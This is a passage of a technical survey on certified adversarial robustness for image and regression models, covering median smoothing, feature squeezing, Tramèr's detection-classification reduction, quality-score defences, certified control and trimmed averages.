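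Attacked images may tend to have smaller certified radii, because many attacks stop just past a decision boundary. Cullen and colleagues consider this a heuristic with no theory behind it, and argue that a defender can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate. That seems too strong when the attacker's budget is known, since a radius above the budget proves that no attack has changed the label. Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use published radii to guide their search, and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

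Cullen and colleagues answer two objections to their position. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other safeguards. The second is that certificates are still a research tool for specialists, who know their limits. They reply that people without technical training will eventually rely on certificates too. Both replies are predictions about how people will behave, and the paper offers no direct evidence for them. The mathematical point doesn't depend on these predictions, and it applies equally to medians. Bounds of 313 and 327 pixels on the edge of a box can belong to a clean image or an attacked one.

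### Comparing the raw output with the smoothed one

The base model's output on the received input, without added noise, has no such guarantee. An attack can change this output a lot while hardly changing the median, so a large gap between the two is a sign of an attack.

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, show how such a gap arises between a classifier's raw label and its majority vote over noisy copies. They altered a photograph until the image classifier ResNet-50 began to mislabel it. They then had to continue in the same direction for a further l2 distance of about 4.0 before the vote changed too. They attribute this to the shape of the decision boundary. The raw label and the vote change at the same point if the boundary is flat, but if the wrong class bulges towards the photograph, most of the noisy copies fall outside the bulge and the vote changes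 later.

For numerical outputs, the comparison can come with a guarantee. The following argument is a derivation from the percentile lemma, not a published theorem. Let h(z) be the median at a received input z. The defender accepts z if f(z) and h(z) differ by at most τ, and flags it otherwise. Suppose that z lies within the budget of a clean input x, and that the certificate computed at z places the clean median within w of h(z). Then

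|f(z) − h(x)| ≤ |f(z) − h(z)| + |h(z) − h(x)| ≤ τ + w.

In the running example of a box edge, w is 7.2 pixels. If τ is 10 pixels, any permitted attack that puts the raw edge more than 17.2 pixels from the clean image's median is certain to be flagged.

Suppose the median for a received image is 322. If the raw edge is at 380, the gap is 58 pixels and the defender flags the image. If the raw edge is at 329, the defender accepts the image. The clean median was then between 314.8 and 329.2, so the raw edge is at most 14.2 pixels from the clean median.

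A few details affect how a defender can use this guarantee:

- With 2,000 noisy copies, w grows to about 8.2 pixels and the guarantee to 18.2.
- Because an attacker can try to widen the limits, the defender should also flag inputs whose limits are too wide.
- The guarantee concerns the clean median, which may differ from the clean raw output. If the clean image would also have passed the test, the two raw outputs differ by at most 2τ + w, or 27.2 pixels.

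The test catches attacks that move the raw output far enough, because the certified bounds limit how far an attack can move the median but not the raw output. An attack that moves the raw edge by five pixels will usually go undetected.

Using the median alone gives a better guarantee, since it stays within 7.2 pixels of the clean median without flagging anything. Comparing the raw output with the median is worthwhile only if the raw output is more accurate on clean images, as it is for YOLOv3, where smoothing cut AP by about a third. A defender could then return the raw output when it agrees with the median, and the median otherwise.

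### False alarms on clean inputs

For a linear model, the raw output and the median are always equal. For a neural network, they can differ on a clean image because the noise hides a small object or because the model's output jumps near that image. The defender has to set τ high enough to tolerate these differences, which weakens the guarantee. For example, if the two differ by more than 40 pixels on 5% of clean images, keeping false alarms at 5% requires τ = 40, and the guarantee weakens to 47.2 pixels.

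Using less noise brings the median closer to the raw output but weakens the certificate. Halving σ to 0.125 moves the limits on the median from the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles to the 0.2nd and 99.8th. Putting a denoiser in front of the model may be a better way to reduce the difference between the two outputs.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, tested a similar comparison on classifiers. Their test checks whether the raw label matches the majority vote and whether the certified radius is at least ε. On CIFAR-10 it flagged at least 93% of the attacks but also at least 93% of the clean images, so it is useless for telling them apart.

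The paper describes a detector that flags an input only if it fails both checks, but the figures fit one that flags an input if it fails either check. At ε = 0.05, the radius check alone flagged 46.0% of clean images and the combination flagged 93.2%. A detector that required both failures could never flag more images than the radius check alone. The either-check version does have a guarantee, because the raw label of an accepted input must equal the vote for the clean image.

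The base classifier had standard training, without noise, so at σ = 0.25 the vote was probably wrong for most clean images, which would explain the false alarms. Zhang and colleagues also tried a classifier trained with noise, but report that smoothing still caused far more false alarms than their own method.

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a system that refuses nearly every input also stops nearly every attack. When *Robust Privacy* (2026) tests attacks on private data, it makes its smoothed classifier always return a label, so that an attack cannot fail only because the classifier refused to answer. *Learning to Verify* (2026) describes judging systems that can refuse by both the quality of their answers and the share of inputs they answer.

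### Feature squeezing and the pixel median filter

The idea of comparing two outputs is older than median smoothing. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) run a classifier on the received image and on a simplified copy, and flag the image if the predictions differ too much. They can simplify the image with a pixel median filter, which removes isolated black or white pixels while keeping edges sharp. They also reduce the number of colour levels and average similar patches.

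To compare predictions, they sum the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, which gives a score between 0 and 2. They choose a threshold that at most 5% of a set of clean images score above, so setting it requires no adversarial examples. The table shows their results for a 2-by-2-pixel median filter and for their best combination of methods. MNIST is a benchmark of handwritten digits.

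| Data | Threshold for the filter | Attacks caught by the filter | Attacks caught by the combination | False alarms of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.003 | 86.8% | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.13 | 83.6% | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.15 | 81.6% | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The thresholds show how irregular the classifiers are on clean images. Filtering hardly changes the prediction for a digit, but it can change the prediction for a photograph so much that the threshold has to be more than half the maximum score. An attack on a photograph can therefore produce a large score and still go undetected.

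The detection rates also vary by attack. On CIFAR-10 the filter detected at least 98% of the examples from a strong attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. It detected only 19% of the examples from the fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks, which changes every pixel a little.

None of these attacks took the defence into account. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that included the filter in the target model and succeeded on every image. Defeating the filter alone didn't require larger perturbations. Their average l2 size was 1.29 on MNIST and 0.205 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.38 and 0.214 without a filter.

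Defeating a detector that combined the filter with fewer colour levels took larger perturbations, of 4.76 and 0.601. He and colleagues still call them small, although they are about three times the size needed without a defence. On CIFAR-10, the detector rated the adversarial examples as less suspicious than clean images, with average scores of 0.168 and 0.225.

Xu and colleagues replied by running the same attack on their own MNIST classifier with a much lower threshold. It succeeded on 68% of images. When they limited the change in each pixel value to 0.3, the rate fell to 1%, but they seem to have clipped finished perturbations to fit the limit. An attack that searched within the limit from the start would probably do better. They also tried choosing the cut-off between black and white at random, which reduced the success rate from 68% to 17%. An attack on three cut-offs at once raised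 it to 47%.

Feature squeezing shared this weakness with other detectors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten other proposed detectors and found that many failed even against attackers who didn't know which defence was in use.

The attack of He and colleagues works because nothing limits how far a perturbation can move the prediction on the filtered image, so an attacker can push both predictions to the same wrong answer. With median smoothing, the percentile lemma provides this limit, so even an attacker who knows the whole defence can't move an accepted output more than τ + w from the clean median.

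### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that letting a model refuse inputs helps less than many researchers had assumed. In the proof, a detector is robust for a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered copy within ε. Anyone with such a detector can use it to build a classifier that never refuses and is robust at distance ε/2.

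1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, return its label.
2. If it rejects z, search the images within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and return that label.

The search always succeeds, because x is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

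The search would take far too long for a real network, so the proof doesn't provide a practical classifier. But the construction needs no additional training data, and there is evidence that data limits robust classifiers more than computing power does. Tramèr therefore uses the theorem to check whether published results are plausible. For 12 of 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The ImageNet results for feature squeezing, one of the 14, implied an accuracy of at least 67% under l2 perturbations of 0.5, when the best classifier reached 54%.

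The reverse construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives any image within ε/2 of it a different label. If the detector accepts an altered copy within ε of a clean image x, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier gives all three the same label.

A certified classifier can do this in practice because its certified radius replaces the search. Suppose the ImageNet classifier of Carlini and colleagues refused every input with a certified radius below 0.5. By Tramèr's argument, no perturbation of size up to 1.0 could then make it mislabel any of the 71% of images that it certifies at radius 0.5. But it would refuse or mislabel the other 29% even without an attack.

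Published certified defences fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector guaranteed 37% accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 per value, and a certified classifier guaranteed 39% at half that limit. When both limits were doubled, the guarantees were 32% and 33%. Tramèr notes that the theorem doesn't imply this agreement, since slow methods could plausibly certify more than fast ones.

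The proof also works for numerical outputs if "correct" means within a fixed distance of the right value. Applied to the comparison of raw and smoothed outputs, it implies a slow method that stays within 17.2 pixels of the clean median at half the perturbation budget. The median already stays within 7.2 pixels at the full budget, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt what the comparison achieves.

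### Certified detection in 2026

Zhang and colleagues call a detector certified if it flags every within-budget perturbation that changes the classifier's label. It doesn't have to flag perturbations that leave the label unchanged, and it may flag clean images.

The proof uses the margin, which is the difference between the highest and second-highest class scores. An attacker with a small budget ε can push an image across a decision boundary but not far beyond it, so the resulting image has a small margin. If the network's scores have a Lipschitz constant L, a successful adversarial example has a margin of at most √2 · L · ε. A detector that flags every input with a margin up to this limit catches all successful adversarial examples within that budget.

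On CIFAR-10, with a network built to have L = 1, the detector caught every successful attack. It also flagged 10.5% of clean images at ε = 0.1, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1.0. By the paper's formulas, the detector's rule is equivalent to refusing inputs with a certified radius below ε. But the paper reports that refusing those inputs gives 22.0% false alarms on the same network at ε = 0.1, so the radius must have been calculated differently in the two cases.

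For ordinary networks L is unknown, and Zhang and colleagues estimate it by running their own attack on the received image for up to ten steps. Let q be the margin of the original label before this attack and q′ the margin after it, which is negative if the label has changed. One of their two detectors flags the image if q + q′ is at most an estimated threshold. Because their attack stays within the budget, this threshold equals q − q′, so the detector flags the image exactly when q′ is zero or less, meaning that a short attack can change its label.

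This detector is similar to Tramèr's reverse construction, but it searches quickly rather than exhaustively and uses a radius of ε instead of ε/2. It works because an adversarial example always has a differently labelled image nearby, the clean original. It falsely flags a clean image if that image is easy to attack. On ImageNet at ε = 0.1, it caught 99.5% of attacks and flagged 9.0% of clean images. At ε = 1.0, it flagged 54.8% of clean images. It took 0.19 seconds per image, compared with 3.8 seconds for smoothing with 512 noisy copies.

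The paper also describes 62% to 82% of the attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier as "both rejected and formally certified". Each certificate proves only that the detector flags that one example, and checking it requires the clean original, which a defender doesn't have, so the result doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch new attacks. When attackers knew the defence and maximised the margin of the wrong class, at most 2.8% of their attacks on ImageNet got through. Attackers might do better by looking for adversarial examples from which the ten-step search fails.

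Making the classifier harder to attack reduces false alarms. Adversarial training cut the false-alarm rate of the paper's other detector on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 32.2% at ε = 0.5, while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

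## Defending quality scores, controllers and adaptive noise levels

Median smoothing can also protect numbers used directly in decisions, such as an image-quality score, a road-grip estimate or a setting for another defence. Whether the certificate is useful depends on how tightly the model's outputs on noisy inputs cluster and how much uncertainty is acceptable in the decision.

### Why people inflate quality scores

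Image-quality models predict how people would rate a picture. Full-reference models compare the picture with an original, while no-reference models score it without one. *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud et al., 2024) lists several reasons to cheat such a model. Some search engines, including Bing, use quality scores to rank images. Public benchmarks use them to compare image-processing software, so a developer can rise in the ranking by inflating the scores without producing better pictures. The video encoder libaom has an option that sharpens videos to raise their score on VMAF, a popular quality measure from Netflix.

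Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021), in *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, raised VMAF scores by up to 218.8% by preprocessing videos. With most of their methods, viewers found the quality unchanged or worse. The researchers also raised scores on VMAF NEG, a version designed to resist such tuning, by up to 23.6%.

Developers can also inflate a quality score by accident. If they train image-processing software to maximise the score, the software can learn to produce visible flaws that raise it.

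### A denoiser that preserves rankings

Noise causes a particular problem here because it lowers the quality that the model is supposed to measure. It can hide compression flaws and fine texture, so good and bad pictures get similar scores. *Stochastic BIQA* therefore puts a small denoiser between the noise and the quality model, as Chiang and colleagues did for object detectors, but trains it specifically for rating images. The training loss has three parts:

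- the difference between the denoised pixels and the original ones
- the difference between the model's scores for the denoised image and the original
- a ranking loss, which penalises pairs of images that the model puts in the wrong order.

Suppose people prefer image A to image B, but after denoising, the model scores A at 60 and B at 65. The pair adds a penalty proportional to the five-point gap. If the scores were reversed, the pair would add no penalty.

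The researchers tested five no-reference models on human-rated photographs from the KonIQ (10,073 images), CLIVE (1,162) and SPAQ (11,125) datasets. They used 2,000 noisy copies and two settings, a weak one (σ = 0.12, ε = 0.06) and a strong one (σ = 0.18, ε = 0.36). The table gives averages for the strong setting. Rank correlation measures how well a model's ranking agrees with people's, and 1 is perfect agreement. The width is the distance between the certified limits, as a share of the model's score range.

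| Defence | KonIQ: correlation lost | KonIQ: width | CLIVE: correlation lost | CLIVE: width | SPAQ: correlation lost | SPAQ: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | 0.38 | 5.3% | 0.43 | 5.5% | 0.25 | 4.9% |
| With an ordinary denoiser | 0.14 | 6.8% | 0.06 | 8.3% | 0.04 | 7.6% |
| With the ranking denoiser | 0.09 | 4.3% | 0.04 | 7.1% | 0.02 | 6.3% |

On KonIQ, a correlation of 0.90 before the defence would drop to 0.52 with plain median smoothing and to 0.81 with the ranking denoiser. In the weak setting, the ranking denoiser lowered the correlation on KonIQ by 0.06, and the width was 1.0%.

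On CLIVE and SPAQ, plain median smoothing has the narrowest bounds but the worst rankings, probably because the noise makes the scores of different images more alike. A model that gave every image the same score would have bounds of zero width, so tightly clustered outputs are useful only if the clusters for different images stay far enough apart.

The researchers also attacked 100 KonIQ images with perturbations of up to 0.36. On average, scores rose by 5.0% of the range without a defence and by 0.14% with the ranking denoiser. The certified limit on the rise was 2.1%. The attack targeted the undefended models, so a direct attack on the smoothed models would probably raise their scores more.

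On a 100-point benchmark, these limits mean that an attack within the budget can typically explain a lead of up to about two points. They are therefore tight enough to rule out that such an attack fully explains a large lead, but not a small one.

The small budget is a bigger problem. Brightening every pixel of a 512 by 384 colour image by a single step changes it by 3.0 in l2 norm, more than eight times the larger budget. The certificate is therefore unlikely to cover the changes in colour and contrast that *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (2019) used to raise scores.

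The denoiser also works less well on unfamiliar images. On a fourth dataset, denoisers trained on one of the other three lowered the correlation by 0.07 to 0.13, while one trained on all three lowered it by 0.04. With 2,000 noisy copies, rating an image takes about 300 times as long as without the defence.

### Adding noise to features instead of pixels

*FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) avoids spoiling the picture by adding noise to features computed from it. The main part of the quality model runs once, on the image as received, and a small network reduces its output to 512 features, each a number between 0 and 1. The method then adds noise to 2,000 copies of these features, rates each copy with a small scoring network and takes the median score.

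The table compares the methods on three no-reference models and the KonIQ images.

| Method | Correlation at σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | Time with certificate | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | 0.66 | 0.38 | −0.04 | 4.2 s | 3.8 s |
| With an ordinary denoiser | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 7.9 s | 7.4 s |
| With the ranking denoiser | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.9 s | 7.4 s |
| *FS-IQA* | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 6.9 s | 0.033 s |

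The noise levels in the last row are not comparable with the others, because σ there refers to noise on features instead of pixels. The paper's headline gain in correlation, about 31%, is an average over all three noise levels and includes full-reference models. Much of the gain comes from σ = 0.5, where pixel noise ruins the image.

The method is faster when no certificate is needed, because it runs the large network only once. It loses most of this speed advantage when it computes a certificate, because it must also calculate how every feature responds to every pixel value.

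The weak point is the guarantee. The percentile lemma gives valid limits for perturbations of the features, but an attacker perturbs the image. To convert one into the other, Shumitskaya and colleagues calculate the Jacobian J, the matrix of slopes of the features at the received image. Its norm ‖J‖ is the largest change in the features per unit of change in the image. With feature noise σ_f, they certify image perturbations up to

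ε = σ_f / ‖J‖.

The formula would be correct if the features were a linear function of the image, but a neural network's slope can be much steeper a short distance away. For example, if a single feature equals x², its slope at x = 0.1 is 0.2. With σ_f = 0.1, the formula allows x to change by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. But moving x from 0.1 to 0.6 changes the feature by 0.35, which is 3.5 times the permitted amount.

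Opazo (2026), discussing a different certificate in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, states that a bound on features covers the input only if there is also a separately justified Lipschitz bound on the network that computes them. *FS-IQA* has no such Lipschitz bound, so its radius is an estimate. The method does not certify an image if ‖J‖ is nearly zero, which happened for 1.5% of images, but this excludes only the most extreme cases.

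*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) has a similar name but adds noise to the input, so its guarantee applies to input perturbations of a given l2 size. It bounds the change in the direction of the smoothed feature vector, not the change in a final score.

### From a camera image to a safe speed

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, use median smoothing to keep a car stable when an attacker alters its camera images. A network estimates the road's cornering stiffness, or how much sideways force the tyres provide for a given slip angle. In their experiments, the stiffness is 20,000–40,000 newtons per radian on snow and 80,000–120,000 on asphalt in sunshine. If an attack makes snow look like dry asphalt, the car will drive too fast.

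Their controller accepts an interval of stiffness values instead of a single estimate. It chooses a speed and steering settings that keep the car stable for every value in the interval. The car is therefore safe if the interval contains the true stiffness. Median smoothing limits the effect of the attack, but the network can also be wrong about an unaltered image, so the theorem assumes that the median for the clean image is within β of the truth. It then uses the interval from

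min(lower limit, median − β) to max(upper limit, median + β).

This interval contains the true stiffness if the limits and the median come from the clean image. The car has only the received image, and an interval computed from that image can exclude the true stiffness. Suppose the true stiffness is 45,000, β is 5,000 and the clean median is 50,000. An attack raises the median to 60,000, with limits of 50,000 and 70,000. The limits correctly contain the clean median, but the formula gives an interval from 50,000 to 70,000, which does not contain the true stiffness.

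The two errors can add up, so the safe interval runs from the lower limit minus β to the upper limit plus β, or 45,000 to 75,000 here. *GUARDIAN* (2026) also widens its bounds by the estimation error, but it calculates those bounds by formal verification of the network instead of smoothing. It allows a planned action only if it is safe for every state in the interval, and otherwise switches to a safe control policy.

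Finding a valid β is also difficult. Yang and colleagues report a small mean squared error on clean images, but an average doesn't limit the error on any particular image.

The tests used images from a driving simulator and two collections of real road images. Without an attack, the measure of instability was 0. An attack on the undefended network raised it to 200 on all three datasets, but with smoothing it stayed at 0. The defence reduced speed very little. In the simulator, the maximum safe speed was 16.82 without an attack or defence, 16.32 under an attack meant to slow the undefended car, and 16.78 with smoothing at σ = 0.25.

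These are measured results, and the paper doesn't report how wide the certified intervals were. It gives the attack size only as 255. If that is an l2 norm on the 0 to 255 scale, it equals 1.0, or 4σ, which is too large to certify even with 100,000 noisy copies.

A second version of the system classifies the weather or road surface by majority vote and converts the class into a stiffness interval. Some mistakes, such as taking heavy rain for snow, only make the car more cautious, so the certificate needs to rule out only labels that would make it drive too fast. This can make the certified radius larger. Attacks still caused some instability in the simulator, measured at 6.36 at the best noise level, compared with 200 for the undefended classifier.

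### When the interval is too wide to use

A controller can respond to a wide stiffness interval by slowing down, but other decisions leave fewer options. In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) smooth models that predict where pedestrians will walk, using 100 noisy copies and a perturbation budget of 0.1. For one model, smoothing raised the average error in the final position only from 1.12 to 1.14 metres, but the worst error within the certified limits averaged 2.07 metres.

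This extra metre matters in a crowd. The smoothed model's predicted path collided with another pedestrian's real path in 10.6% of cases, but the certified region contained at least one other pedestrian in 57%. A planner that treated every such overlap as a possible collision would raise an alarm in more than half of cases.

Making the outputs cluster more tightly narrows the certified region. Bahari and colleagues added a Wiener filter, a classical method for removing noise from signals, before the prediction model. At the same accuracy, the farthest point of the certified region was then 0.78 metres from the prediction, down from 1.20 metres. More noise also narrowed the region but made the predictions less accurate.

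### Attacking the choice of noise level

The best noise level σ for majority-vote smoothing differs from image to image, so Hase and colleagues train a second network, a selector, to choose σ for each input. But an attacker could use a small perturbation to make the selector choose so little noise that the vote offers hardly any protection, or so much that the classifier can't recognise the image.

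Adapting the noise level to each input undermines the proof of the certified bounds, which requires the same noise level for the clean image and the altered one. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns that methods with input-dependent noise may violate this condition.

The selector outputs a number, so Hase and colleagues protect it with median smoothing. For perturbations smaller than a budget D, the percentile lemma gives a lowest and a highest noise level that the selector can choose. They then certify the classifier as follows:

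1. For each possible noise level, calculate the label and the certified radius at the received image.
2. If any level gives the wrong label or no certified answer, set the radius to 0.
3. Otherwise, take the smallest radius.
4. If this is larger than D, reduce it to D, because the limits on the noise level don't hold beyond that.

Suppose the smoothed selector chooses σ = 0.50, and a perturbation of up to 0.2 could move this choice anywhere between 0.40 and 0.65. If the classifier's certified radius is 0.35 at σ = 0.40, 0.42 at 0.50 and 0.15 at 0.65, and no level in between has a smaller radius than 0.15, the final radius is 0.15. This is sound because the ordinary theorem guarantees the label at whichever noise level the attack produces.

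The guarantee requires checking every noise level in the interval, which contains infinitely many. In their experiments, Hase and colleagues checked only the lowest, the highest and the median. An unchecked level could give a smaller radius or a different label, so their certified results are approximate.

On CIFAR-10, choosing the noise level for each image gave better certified accuracy than a fixed level if the selector was not attacked. When the certificate also covered attacks on the selector, accuracy was close to the fixed level's for small budgets but worse for larger ones. Restricting the selector to a fixed range, such as 0.16 to 0.24 for a classifier trained with noise of 0.25, reduced this drop in accuracy. The restriction limits the damage from an attack of any size, but it also removes much of the freedom to adapt the noise to each image.

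An attack designed with full knowledge of the defence greatly reduced the accuracy of the system with an unprotected selector. The system with median smoothing lost less accuracy under this attack, but was slightly less accurate on clean images.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the infinite set of levels by letting the selector choose from only two or three. They use a majority vote to certify that the chosen level stays exactly the same within some radius. The final radius is the smaller of the selector's and the classifier's. The extra vote raised the time per CIFAR-10 image from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds.

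The table shows their certified accuracy on ImageNet.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Always 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 or 1.0, chosen per image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The adaptive system covers the whole range of radii, but at each radius in the table one of the fixed noise levels does better, even though only the adaptive system's classifier had extra training for this task. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive system beat the fixed levels only at radii of about 1.75 and above, where it certified fewer than 9% of images. A defender who knows the maximum size of the attacker's perturbation in advance would usually do better with a single well-chosen noise level.

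## Other ways to smooth numeric outputs

Several other summaries of noisy outputs also come with a guarantee, but they require different information about the outputs and give different bounds on how far the result can move. The running example of a box edge is used here to compare them. Its noisy outputs follow a normal distribution around pixel 320 with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, and a perturbation of 1.44σ can move the median by at most 7.2 pixels.

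### Averages bounded by the distribution of outputs

The range-based bound uses only the average and the width of the picture, so in this example it allows the average to move by 272 pixels. Kumar and colleagues replace it with a bound that uses the whole distribution of outputs.

1. Run the model on noisy copies and record the share of outputs above each of many thresholds.
2. Use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to put limits on all the true shares at once.
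3. Apply the formula for worst-case shares at every threshold.
4. Multiply each worst-case share by the gap to the next threshold and add up the results.

The last step works because an average equals the lowest possible output plus the area under the curve of shares. Kumar and colleagues use the method to bound either a classifier's average score for a class or the average margin by which that class beats every other.

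With exact shares, this bound matches the median's 7.2 pixels in the running example, and it is tighter when outliers are common. If 10% of the outputs are at pixel 640, the upper limit on the average is about 502, compared with 640 for the median.

With a finite sample, the bound on the average becomes much wider. With 2,000 copies, the inequality has a margin of 5.5 percentage points, so the method must allow for 5.5% of the outputs lying at the far edge of the picture, even if no sampled output does. A perturbation could raise that share to 44%, which puts the limits about 143 pixels on either side of 320. With 100,000 copies the limits are still about 58 pixels away, while the median's limits are 8.2 pixels away with only 2,000 copies. Exact binomial limits at each threshold would narrow the gap, but no sample can rule out very rare outliers.

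### Averages bounded by variance and gradient

Zhang and Frank bound the average of the noisy outputs without knowing the outputs' range. Their simplest bound uses only the outputs' variance V. They derive it with the calculus of variations, but a shorter argument gives the same result.

1. The average at x + δ equals the average at x after giving each noisy copy a weight. The weight is the probability density of that copy under the noise around x + δ, divided by its density under the noise around x.
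2. The change in the average is therefore the average product of two quantities, the output's distance from its mean and the weight's distance from 1.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of the outputs times the standard deviation of the weights.
4. For Gaussian noise, the standard deviation of the weights is √(e^(r²) − 1), where r = ‖δ‖/σ.

If a user can tolerate a change of up to τ, solving for the size of the perturbation gives the certified radius

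R = σ · √(log(1 + τ²/V)),

with the natural logarithm. In the running example, variance alone allows a shift of 5 × √(e^(1.44²) − 1), or 13.2 pixels. The bound is wider than the median's because it must cover a model whose output grows exponentially along the perturbation. Such a model can have the same variance, but its outputs wouldn't follow a normal distribution.

Adding the gradient of the average gives the tighter formula quoted earlier, which again allows a shift of 7.2 pixels for a linear model. The table gives the largest shifts in pixels for σ = 0.25 and outputs with a standard deviation of 5.

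| Budget ε | Median, normal outputs | Average, variance alone | Average with gradient, linear model | Average with gradient, no linear trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.36 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 7.2 | 11.0 |
| 0.50 | 10.0 | 36.6 | 10.0 | 35.2 |

A bound computed from the variance alone is nearly as tight as one computed from the full distribution when the perturbation budget is small, but much looser when the budget is large. Adding the gradient doesn't always tighten the bound. For example, at ε = 0.36, if a linear trend explains about 30% of the variance, the bound is 13.2 pixels with or without the gradient.

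The guarantee also depends on estimates of the variance and the gradient. Zhang and Frank use confidence intervals that become accurate only as the sample grows, and they acknowledge that the intervals may not be strictly valid for a finite sample. Rare outliers can make the variance estimate far too low. For example, if a model outputs 100,000 on one noisy copy in 100,000 and otherwise behaves as in the running example, a sample of 5,000 copies misses the outlier 95% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then about 5, when the true value is about 316. The limits on the median are still valid for this model because they rely only on the binomial distribution.

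### Trimmed averages

Trimmed averages, which range from the mean to the median, have a certificate of their own. Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, sort n noisy outputs K_1 ≤ … ≤ K_n, drop k = αn of them at each end, rounded to a whole number, and return

(K_{k+1} + … + K_{n−k}) / (n − 2k).

The guarantee builds on *RS-Reg* (Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers. The user chooses a range of acceptable outputs. If a share p_A of the noisy outputs falls inside it, the formula for worst-case shares gives the smallest share that can remain inside after a perturbation. A trimmed average is sure to be acceptable if no more than k of the n outputs are outside the range, because trimming then removes every output outside it. The binomial distribution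 gives the probability that this condition holds.

Rekavandi and colleagues give an example with 50 copies, each with a 90% chance of an acceptable output. Without trimming, all 50 outputs must be acceptable, and the probability of that is 0.5%. Trimming 15% of the outputs at each end raises the probability of an acceptable result to 94%, and trimming 20% raises it to 99%.

The certificate applies to the number the system actually outputs, even if the system uses only a few copies. But the percentile lemma covers the true median, so a finite sample needs the extra step described earlier.

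More trimming always gives a larger certified radius. In the running example, 95.4% of the outputs lie within 10 pixels of 320. If the result from 50 copies must fall in this range with 99% probability, trimming 20% at each end certifies a radius of 0.41σ, and trimming 48% certifies about 1.25σ. Trimming less can improve accuracy, because an ordinary average of normally distributed outputs has less sampling error than their median.

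Even with unlimited copies and trimming close to one half, the trimming certificate's radius would be only 1.69σ, compared with 2σ from the percentile lemma for the same range. The trimming certificate adds up the misses on both sides, 4.6% in all. The percentile lemma counts each side separately, at 2.3%, because an output below the range can't help push the median above it. For a perturbation of 1.44σ, the trimming certificate needs a range of 8.9 pixels on either side, while the percentile lemma needs 7.2.

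*RS-Reg* uses an ordinary average, which is sensitive to outliers. If all the acceptable outputs sit at the edge of the acceptable range, a single bad one can push the average out. To certify the average, *RS-Reg* therefore widens the range by a chosen factor and assumes that the model's outputs have known limits. For example, if the acceptable range is 310 to 330 in a picture 640 pixels wide, and it is widened to 290 to 350, the average stays within the wider range as long as no more than about 6% of the outputs are bad. A median stays within the original range as long as fewer than half are bad.

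Both methods have certified a system that works out a camera's position from a photograph. For a large courtyard, *RS-Reg* accepted errors of up to 5 metres, then widened that limit to 15. With 35% trimming at each end, Rekavandi and colleagues obtained almost the same certified errors without widening the limit. They estimated p_A from 100 copies at 75% confidence, far below the 99.9% or more usual for votes.

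*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) independently tested trimmed smoothing, with less encouraging results. It studied a mathematical model of very wide networks, which become more vulnerable the longer they train. Trimmed smoothing kept the error under attack stable on one-dimensional synthetic data but performed poorly on high-dimensional and real data.

### A guarantee around the raw output or the smoothed one

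Rekavandi and colleagues centre the acceptable range on the base model's output without noise. Zhang and Frank object that users receive the smoothed output and so need to know how far an attack can move it.

The choice of centre can greatly change the certified radius. Suppose the raw edge is at 329 while the noisy outputs cluster around 320. A tolerance of 10 pixels around the raw output gives a range from 319 to 339, which contains only 58% of the noisy outputs. Even with unlimited copies and trimming close to one half, the certified radius is 0.2σ, compared with 1.69σ for a range centred on 320.

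Zhang and Frank add that moving the centre to the smoothed output invalidates the trimming guarantee, because the centre then depends on the noisy copies. That is true if the same copies are used to compute the centre and estimate p_A. A defender can avoid this by using one batch for the centre and a fresh batch for p_A.

A range around the raw output is useful for detecting attacks. If a received input gets such a certificate, then with the stated probability its raw output is close to what the smoothed model would return for the clean input. Comparing the raw output with the median gives a similar guarantee.

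### The MNIST rotation test

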